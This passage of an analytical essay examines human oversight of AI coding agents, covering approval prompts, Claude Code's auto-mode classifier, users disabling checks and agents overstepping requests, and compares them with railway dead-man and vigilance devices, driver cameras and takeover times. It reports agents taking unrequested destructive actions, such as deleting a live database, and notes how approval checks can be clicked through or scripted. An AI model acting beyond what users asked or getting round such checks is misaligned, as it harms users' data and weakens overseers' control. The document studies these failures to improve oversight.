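Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want the classifier to do better than people. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, though keen users may have been more likely to adopt it. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but both percentages depend on which dangerous commands it chose. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that it still misses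 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about hidden malicious instructions.

The testers' circumstances probably made them less careful in some ways and more careful in others. They were not working on their own code, had no database to lose, and may have assumed the test environment was safe. Developers who know a project could also recognise a command that makes no sense there. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. They also encountered one danger in a single session, whereas a developer may approve thousands of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one. Research on rare targets suggests the developer would be more likely to miss it.

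The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, because each tester saw only one planted command. The two figures therefore come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the start. For example, testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts quickly, so they could be overrepresented late in sessions. To show that prompts cause the decline, the experimenters would have to randomly assign the position of the planted command and include the testers who never reached it.

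Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they were reluctant to refuse, unable to recognise the danger, or not reading the commands.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic article gave the rate as 93%). This rate alone doesn't show how well they catch dangerous commands, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that many click through by reflex. Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer should approve most of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. A reviewer who caught every dangerous command but also refused 2.9% of the harmless ones would approve 97%, as would someone who refused 3% of commands at random and missed nearly every dangerous one.

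The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they do read some of what it shows them. Unlike a single command, a plan is written for a person to read and covers a whole task, and the user usually has an opinion about how to do that task. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, because the agent just keeps planning.

Many of those rejections probably concern the direction of the work rather than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% therefore doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous step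 in a plan. The agent may also depart from the plan after users approve it.

### What developers say they do

Surveys by university researchers suggest that people read prompts selectively. Of the 107 software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

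However, 77% of them said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. That would be a sensible way to divide their attention, as the nurses did when they came quickly for alarms that mattered. Anthropic's testers refused few of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that this approach works less well than people think, at least in a test environment. A user must notice that a request is unusual before giving it extra attention.

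People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often did this for at least one of seven kinds of action, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. An action such as sending a password to another computer may leave no trace in the code, so even an excellent code reviewer would not find it afterwards.

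Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that telling developers about past accidents does little to make them review actions more closely, though it doesn't show that warnings make people careless.

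People are describing their own habits here, which doesn't measure how well they catch dangerous commands. Nobody has yet published a comparison of how well the same developers catch them in their first week and six months later.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users have stopped some approval prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python script can delete a database. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of all users with a very broad rule could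 be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks, and that 62% of users had either tried that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% combines very different decisions. Someone who chooses "don't ask again" for a test command they keep approving makes their remaining prompts more useful.

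OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority automatically allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set the software to always allow a command that starts another agent without safeguards. A company would be wrong to count these people as human fallbacks, since most dangerous commands would never reach them.

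In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how far users move from prompts to interruptions as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

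The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are following the work, but it doesn't show that they would stop a destructive command. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. Users who have switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so some of these interruptions may replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the beginning.

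### Letting a classifier decide first

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Claude Code still runs read-only commands and edits inside the project folder without review, and a classifier judges most other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick check that outputs only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action at greater length and makes the final decision.

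The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. This would have helped Grigorev, who found the agent's reason for deleting everything logical. The current default rules also block "terraform destroy", the command he let through.

In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, an early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

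Users know what they meant, so these are the mistakes they should be best at catching. Anthropic's experiment tested that ability poorly, because the testers were doing assigned work and the commands were clearly dangerous. The 5% may therefore underestimate how much an attentive developer's review adds on their own project.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower its percentage even if the mode were no safer. Users also chose their mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

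### The calls that remain

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the blocked action. OpenAI's version also greatly reduces interruptions. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three.

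Three calls are much easier to read carefully than 720. But the person is now asked only about actions that the classifier has blocked. They can correct it when it is too strict, but no prompt will show them a dangerous action that it wrongly allowed. They can catch those actions only by watching the agent or by having set a rule that requires asking them first.

The person can also undo a correct block. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have stopped. If one in ten of those blocked commands had reached a person who approved at the same rate, the share stopped would have fallen from 89% to about 81%. People might well be more careful about an action that a classifier had just refused several times. However, Anthropic tells users in its documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems.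 Users who find this true will learn that approving the action is normally the right response.

In an independent experiment, people approved actions that a filter had flagged. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. A third group wrote rules in advance about when the agent should act, ask or refrain.

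| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

When the model filtered the prompts, 70% of them concerned an action that went too far, compared with 39% when people were asked to approve every action. Yet people did not block more of the actions that went too far. The six-point difference between those groups could be due to chance, but the result does not support the hope that fewer, more relevant prompts automatically get better answers. People who wrote rules set 81% of them to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

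People caught far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, probably because the session was short, the prompts used plain language and the agent overstepped so often. Some approvals were reasonable. Among those asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. The experiment therefore measures whether people keep an agent to its instructions more than whether they stop a disaster.

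### Whether to keep the routine prompts

By a rough calculation, routine approval adds little protection if people answer prompts as the testers did. Suppose an agent attempts one harmful action in every 10,000, and 720 of those 10,000, including the harmful one, would produce a prompt. If users also had to approve everything that the classifier allowed, they would answer about 126,000 prompts for each extra harmful action they stopped, which would take 175 hours at five seconds per prompt. Prompts also lead people to set broad rules and run unchecked sessions, which remove the check on dangerous commands as well as safe ones.

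If careful reviewers caught half of what the classifier missed, however, each extra catch would take about 13,000 prompts, or 18 hours, which is worth spending to protect two and a half years of student work. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A backup would still protect the database with less effort than either kind of reviewer. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

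Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use to AI agents and conclude that companies should design systems to support the overseer. They recommend well-placed pauses, training, and interfaces that help people regain their understanding of the work. Their position paper doesn't test whether those measures would make people catch more dangers. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that someone who has let an agent run for months can return to careful review whenever called on. But it doesn't justify a prompt every ten seconds, since clicking Yes without reading does little to preserve skill.

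Some developers already reserve manual approval for a few kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code. Anthropic picked these customers, but other developers have similar preferences. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

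Fewer prompts should help because a larger share of them would be dangerous. Suppose a company narrows the 720 prompts to the 20 riskiest, and the harmful action is still among them. For the rational operator with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal hit rate rises from 37% to 93%. Yan's results suggest that real people may not adjust so well. The information people can inspect probably matters too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to live systems without scrutiny. A prompt that showed which database a command would delete, and whether a backup existed, would give people something similar to inspect.

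## Checking that the operator is present and alert

A prompt that shows what a command would delete is useful only if somebody alert reads it. A coding agent that waits for approval does nothing while the operator is asleep, but an operator who watches a running system, or has to answer an alarm within seconds, must be present and alert all the time. The Tempe operator was present but not watching the road. Railways have tried for decades to check that lone drivers are alert, and their accident reports describe in detail how such checks fail.

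All devices that check alertness measure it indirectly, through something an alert operator would normally do, so they fail when somebody can do that thing without being alert.

| What the device measures | Example | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A dead-man pedal | A slumped driver whose legs hold it down, or a weight in place of a foot |
| Recent activity | A timer that restarts when the driver moves a control | Movements that are habitual or wrong |
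| Acknowledgement | A button to press when a light or tone comes on | A driver who presses it by reflex |
| Gaze | A camera that tracks the head and eyes | A driver who looks at a signal without taking it in |
| Understanding | A driver repeats an instruction over the radio | A driver who understood it and has since dozed off |

### Holding down a pedal

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve near Waterfall, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The official report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after the train left Waterfall station. The train kept accelerating at full power and reached the curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h.

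The dead-man control should have stopped the train, but the driver weighed about 118 kg, and his legs were probably heavy enough to keep the foot pedal down after he lost consciousness. The investigators measured this type of pedal on six trains. It took a push of 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, to set the pedal, which then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The railway had never specified a minimum for this release force.

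Three police volunteers with the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a train simulator. A person of more than 110 kg with both feet well forward held the pedal down by leg weight alone. Someone of the driver's weight who sat with crossed legs could hold it down with one foot, and knees or feet could also catch under the desk or a heater. Repeating some of the tests on a real train gave similar results. The tests show that an unconscious driver could have held the pedal down, but not that this driver did. The train's data recorders might have settled the question, but the railway had never switched them on.

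The railway had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor reported that resting both feet at the front of the pedal, or jamming them under the heater, held it down. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce this, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. A large railway is likely to employ some drivers of that weight. Studies and risk assessments followed, but the investigators found no evidence that the railway had made the pedal safer.

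Routine checks did not reveal the problem either. Drivers tested the pedal every day and engineers every 90 days, but the only engineering test on record was to press the pedal and see whether a light came on. The pedal was meant to release if the driver collapsed, and this test did not show whether it would.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately. Drivers told the investigators that colleagues wedged a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The rear cab of the wrecked train had wear marks consistent with a flagstick, and so did all 29 other cars in a random sample. Eight of those 29 also had a gum-like substance, apparently to stop a stick from slipping. Anecdotal evidence suggested that maintenance staff propped the pedal with flags too, so they may have made some of the marks, but the NSW Ministry of Transport thought the extent of the marks and the gum made drivers the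 more likely cause. It found no evidence that the driver who died had ever propped the pedal. The marks don't show how common the practice was, because a few people who worked on many trains could have made all of them.

On 8 February 1986 a freight train passed a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and collided head-on with a passenger train, killing 23 people. A public inquiry heard that many drivers found the dead-man pedal tiring to hold down, so they put a heavy weight on it, often a worn-out brake shoe. The collision destroyed the leading locomotive, so the inquiry could not establish whether its driver had done this. The freight train's second locomotive had a more advanced device that required regular responses, but the railway's practice was to put the locomotive with the more comfortable cab in front.

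The dead-man control was uncomfortable in Sydney too, where drivers had reported injuries similar to repetitive strain. People have a reason to bypass a safety device that is unpleasant to use all day, even if they don't want to sleep or read.

A control can also stay pressed without any trick or unusual body weight. Seven people died in a tram crash at Croydon, London, in 2016. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) reports that the driver had lost awareness but was still pressing down on the controller. Mok calls this an inherent design defect. The device correctly detected the pressure, but that was poor evidence that the driver was aware of the track.

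### Answering an alert without noticing it

A vigilance control, or alerter, runs a timer that restarts when the driver presses a button or, on many trains, moves another control. If the timer runs low, a light flashes, then a tone sounds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the train brakes. Wedging a control in place with a stick doesn't keep the timer from running out, because each restart requires a new action.

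The Waterfall train had no vigilance control. Its driver probably did nothing in about the last 70 seconds before the crash, and the investigators concluded that the type of vigilance control on some other local trains would have slowed the train enough to prevent the accident. A device with a 90-second cycle, however, would have acted too late.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a collision between trains that do have one. *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) describes how two iron-ore trains were queuing to unload at Port Hedland, Western Australia, before dawn on 2 March 2024. When the train in front moved up, the driver behind followed, intending to stop 200 metres behind it, and then answered four audible alerts.

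| Time of answer | Seconds after the tone began | Distance to the train ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4:33:28 | 5 | 543 m |
| 4:34:49 | 3 | 472 m |
| 4:36:08 | 4 | 304 m |
| 4:37:28 | 5 | 47 m |

The train hit the stationary train at 12 km/h, 14 seconds after the driver last answered an alert. Nobody was hurt. The driver remembered nothing between setting off and the impact, and the ATSB concluded that the driver had answered the alerts without being aware of doing so. The driver also couldn't remember answering four other audible alerts about an hour earlier. The memory loss alone doesn't prove that the driver was unaware at the time, but the driver also never braked as the gap closed, and had increased the power three seconds after answering the first of the final alerts. A device that measures activity would have registered that increase as evidence that the driver was alert.

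This driver was responding well by the usual measures, answering every tone within five seconds and at least ten seconds before the automatic brake would have applied. Asking whether the driver felt alert would not have helped much either, because the driver recalled feeling wide awake after three days of badly broken sleep between night shifts.

A similar failure at Jumperkine, also in Western Australia, was fatal. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) describes a lone driver who, at about two in the morning on 24 December 2019, had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The driver then passed a yellow signal and a red one without slowing, hit a stopped grain train and died. For about six minutes before the red signal, the driver's only recorded action was to press the vigilance button. The ATSB attributed the failure to too little sleep and the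 time of night, though the driver may have expected another green signal after so many.

This locomotive allowed 40 seconds of inactivity before the light came on. A driver with nothing else to do would have to press the button about 80 times an hour, often enough to learn to do it without thinking. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because less frequent alerts would make this habit less likely but could mean that the train isn't stopped in time.

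The network controller was another potential safeguard at Jumperkine. An alarm showed that the train had passed a red signal, but the controller took about 42 seconds to begin calling the driver. By then the driver had been braking hard for seven seconds, and the trains collided five seconds later. The controller was not busy, was looking at the screen when the alarm appeared, and remembered trying to call soon afterwards. The network's rules required a call but did not require it to be immediate. A device that checked whether the controller was present and awake would have found nothing wrong.

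The ATSB lists five earlier accidents, from 1990 to 2010, in which tired or inattentive crews kept answering vigilance alerts. One was a collision in New South Wales in 1997. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) reviewed the vigilance device afterwards in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* and concluded that drivers could operate it largely automatically. Their review includes stories of drivers pressing an imaginary button in their car on the way home, or on their partner at night.

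These cases don't show how often alerters fail. A driver who dozes off and wakes at the tone causes no accident, so nobody investigates, and some drivers say that alerters do wake them. But a simple calculation shows why an answer is such weak evidence. Suppose a driver is too drowsy to notice a signal 10% of the time, and answers every alert when alert and 90% of alerts when drowsy. The driver will answer 99% of alerts overall. After any one answer, the chance that the driver is alert is

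0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 91%

which is hardly more than the 90% before it. A missed alert, by contrast, would be proof of drowsiness in this example.

The timing of the answers might be more informative. The Jumperkine driver usually answered the light at the start of the journey but mostly waited for the tone in the last 35 minutes. The Port Hedland driver's answers also slowed during the shift. In an incident in August 2019, another driver for Pacific National, which operated the Jumperkine train, was probably asleep and answered only the tone. A computer could look for this change. But all three cases are known because something went wrong. A railway would first have to find out how often alert drivers also wait for the tone, or the check might only add another source of false alarms.

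### Making a reflex answer harder

After the Port Hedland collision, the mining company BHP proposed changing the alerts from fixed to random intervals. The change is aimed at drivers who learn the rhythm and press the button before the light comes on. This habit works well when the interval never changes, and researchers who filmed drivers after the 1997 collision found that it was very strong. An Australian standard also limits how often drivers can respond early.

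Random intervals would probably not have prevented either collision. The Port Hedland driver answered only after the tone had started, and the Jumperkine driver rarely seems to have answered early. A New South Wales regulator objected more generally in 2006 that if drivers respond automatically to the alert, changing when it comes would not break the habit. The ATSB knows of no experiment that compares fixed with random intervals.

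BHP also proposed requiring different inputs for consecutive answers. This should interrupt the habit of repeating the same input, although drivers could probably learn a sequence of two or three buttons too. Pacific National's investigation of the August 2019 incident had recommended both random intervals and a combination of actions, but the company had not introduced them before the Jumperkine collision. Haworth and colleagues expected their own proposals to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

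A cognitive alerter would instead set a small task that requires the driver to know what is happening, such as naming the colour of the last signal. In the example above, suppose an alert driver always answers correctly and a drowsy one does so 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the chance that the driver is alert from 90% to 98%. Real drivers might differ a great deal from these invented figures. The task would also take attention away from the track, and drivers who had to do it 80 times an hour might learn to do it without much thought, so it is better suited to a few important moments.

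There was such a moment at Jumperkine about 26 minutes before the collision, when the controller announced over an open radio channel that the grain train would have to stop. The driver of the following train did not have to reply. The network now requires controllers to tell the driver of a following train about a stopped train ahead and to get an acknowledgement. If the driver repeats the instruction, the controller has some evidence that the driver has understood it, but the driver can still fall asleep before reaching the stopped train.

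Pacific National also put a second person in the cab between midnight and six on some routes. A colleague can notice many things that a button can't detect, but can also miss a problem. The guard on the Waterfall train could have applied the emergency brake, but he realised that something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place. At least 37% of trains that month had exceeded the speed limit on that stretch, so a fast train was not unusual.

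### Watching the driver's eyes

Cameras can monitor a driver for drowsiness without requiring any action from the driver. Mok calculates that a proposed camera-based design could detect a sleeping driver in 2 seconds, compared with 65 seconds for existing British devices. At 125 miles per hour, a train covers 3.6 km in 65 seconds. However, a test in a simulated locomotive cab suggests that detection within 2 seconds will be hard to achieve.

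In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested two eye trackers for the US Federal Railroad Administration. Nine locomotive engineers drove a long, dull night journey in front of a single camera, and five of them also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera tracked head position well for at least 85% of every trip. But it tracked the pupils, which it needed to work out where the engineers were looking, poorly for more than half of every trip.

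The camera lost track of people when they stood up or moved around. Tired drivers do this to stay awake, so the camera was most likely to fail when it was most needed. One gap lasted more than four minutes, and the camera alone could not have shown whether the driver had collapsed out of view. The glasses moved with the wearer but slipped on the nose, and they once wrongly recorded more than three minutes of closed eyes because they were out of position.

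The camera system recorded 64 spells of inattention longer than ten seconds. Four of the people who wore the glasses accounted for 58 of these, and the two devices seem to have interfered with each other, so many of the 64 may be errors. But several participants said they had struggled to stay focused. The researchers had no independent record of when people were inattentive, so they couldn't tell which of the 64 were real. They concluded that neither device was ready for real cabs. Several cameras might solve the problem of movement, but they would cost more, and drivers may object to constant filming.

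Combining devices could reduce false alarms. Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, simulated a cab that sounded an alert only when an eyelid monitor and an activity monitor both indicated drowsiness. This cut false alarms by a factor of ten and raised the share of missed alarms by only a few percent. If two monitors each raise a false alarm in 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so in only 1%. The simulation relied on assumptions about how drivers behave, and Aboukhalil recommended testing the idea with a prototype. Even a more accurate alert would do little good if a drowsy driver could cancel it with a reflexive press.

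Even a perfect camera would measure only the driver's eyes. Mok notes that drivers on familiar routes can lose all memory of a stretch of the journey, a state that only brain activity would reveal. A driver in that state might look straight at a red signal without registering it.

### Steering wheels and cabin cameras

Carmakers face the same problem with partial automation, because drivers tend to disengage as they get used to it. Tesla's Autopilot checks for a hand on the wheel with a sensor that is much like a dead-man pedal. The sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, and some drivers have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. Many Teslas also have a camera that faces the driver.

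On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall followed an investigation by the American car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

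Tesla's remedy was a software update that made warnings larger on some models and increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Another change made it clearer when automatic steering had switched off, but drivers of cars already on the road could choose whether to enable this change and could later disable it.

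In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars. In nine of them, the car hit something or someone in its path. Another six happened on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental cancellation of the automatic steering. The crash count alone can't show whether the update made crashes less frequent, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage of cars with and without it.

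In a preliminary NHTSA test, testers covered the camera in an updated car and found no difference from the old software in when the warnings began. This suggests that drivers could avoid some of the stricter monitoring by covering the camera, though the test did not examine every part of the remedy, such as the suspensions.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures how many cars have the software, not how many drivers are paying attention. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an NBC investigation found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel and 13 cases in which people were fined for dangerous use.

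*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress then called on NHTSA to address misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. The lawmaker also asked whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the monitoring works.

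Forty-three videos suggest that a driver can fall asleep without the car immediately detecting it, but they can't establish how often drivers fall asleep or how long the cars take to respond. A regulator would need to know both to find out whether monitoring works.

### What an "acknowledge" button can prove

Driving a train and reviewing software are different jobs, so this evidence applies to people who review AI agents only by inference. The closest equivalent of the vigilance button is an "acknowledge" button that a reviewer must click to keep an agent running. The railway accidents suggest that a click proves little more than that somebody was there. It may not even prove that, because a short script can click the button, just as a flagstick can hold down a pedal.

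The button is still useful for an agent that should stop when its reviewer has left or collapsed. The company should treat a missed click as a serious warning, but it shouldn't use the share of prompts answered as its estimate of how often the reviewer is present and alert.

Before relying on the button, the company should test it in the situations it is meant to detect. A tester could leave the desk, pretend to be asleep with a hand on the mouse, or watch a film and click whenever the prompt appears. If the agent keeps running while the tester watches the film, the button only checks that someone is present, and the company needs another way to check attention.

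For the few most dangerous actions, the system could ask the reviewer a question about the action itself. Grigorev seems to have thought the agent was deleting only duplicates, so if a prompt had asked how many live databases the command would delete, he would presumably have answered none. Software could have compared his answer with Terraform's list of what it was about to destroy, and held the command because the two did not match. The correct answer must come from a source other than the agent's explanation. Making the reviewer type the database's name would be a weaker check, because people can copy a name without thinking about what the database contains.

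Questions like this would also measure how carefully a reviewer reads commands and how well they understand them, which ordinary approvals can't. Even a reviewer who had never met a real danger would have a record of right and wrong answers about harmless commands. If their score fell from 95% in the first week to 70% on day 180, the company would know that they had begun to read less carefully or to understand less. A good score would be less conclusive, because reviewers may learn to look only for what the questions cover. Someone whose questions were always about databases could still miss a swapped infrastructure record.

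## Giving the operator time, and choosing what happens without an answer

A reviewer needs longer to work out how many databases a command would delete than to click a button. The extra time causes no trouble when the agent waits for the answer, but a car or a running program keeps going in the meantime. The designer of such a system has to compare the time a good response takes with the time available, and decide what the system will do if no answer comes.

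### Adding up a response

To respond to an escalation, an operator has to notice it, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The action then needs time to work. A car takes several seconds to brake, and Terraform had already created some duplicates when Grigorev cancelled the job. The operator can avert the harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + time for the action to work < time from the escalation until the harm is irreversible

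Suppose an agent is deleting old files from a drive with no backup, and its software warns the operator that some of the files may still be in use. The operator is working in another program and takes three minutes to notice the warning, four to read what the agent has done, one to decide, and half a minute to stop the agent. The total is 8.5 minutes. If the agent will delete an important file seven minutes after the warning, the operator is too late. A louder warning that the operator noticed within half a minute would bring the total down to six minutes and save the file. A quicker stop button would cut at most half a minute, which would not be enough.

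### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have timed such responses for cars that drive themselves and occasionally ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

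In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. At Tempe, Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, so an operator who took the average time would have had a quarter of a second left for braking or steering to take effect.

The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and probably saw no reason to hurry. Drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time, but they don't use all the extra time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews an experiment in which raising the time available from 3 to 15 seconds lengthened the average takeover time by only one second, leaving 11 more seconds for the manoeuvre itself.

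Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies. The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
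| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

A handheld device slows drivers down partly because moving their arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. An operator who supervises agents already has both hands at the keyboard, so the 1.33 seconds is a poor guide to how much another task would delay them. Other work is more likely to delay them by making them miss the message or forget what the agent was doing.

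Averages also obscure the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In an experiment that gave drivers seven seconds, which Liang and colleagues also review, young people talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of such drivers would not start to steer or brake within the seven seconds. Another experiment found that drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions acceptably rare. To have four of the seven seconds left, drivers would have to take over within three, and about two-thirds of the phone users would be too slow. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different scenarios. Real results could be worse, because researchers left drivers who never responded out of the averages.

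Liang and colleagues call the time left after the takeover a buffer. Across ten studies, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of six seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in eight of the ten, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so six seconds may be closer to the minimum than to the ideal.

Liang and colleagues also argue that an unnecessarily long time budget makes takeovers worse, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. The experiments they cite mostly show that the benefit of extra time levels off, which is weaker evidence for that claim. In one, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

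### From touching the controls to driving well

Some researchers measure a driver's response time up to the moment the hands return to the wheel, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding the road ahead. According to Liang and colleagues, this time hardly varies between takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. If so, the movement resembles a train driver's press of the vigilance button.

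Other researchers measure takeover time up to the first conscious steering or braking, which they usually detect as a wheel turn of more than two degrees or a brake pedal press of more than 10%. This is a better measure, but a startled driver can also jerk the wheel by two degrees. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover is safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

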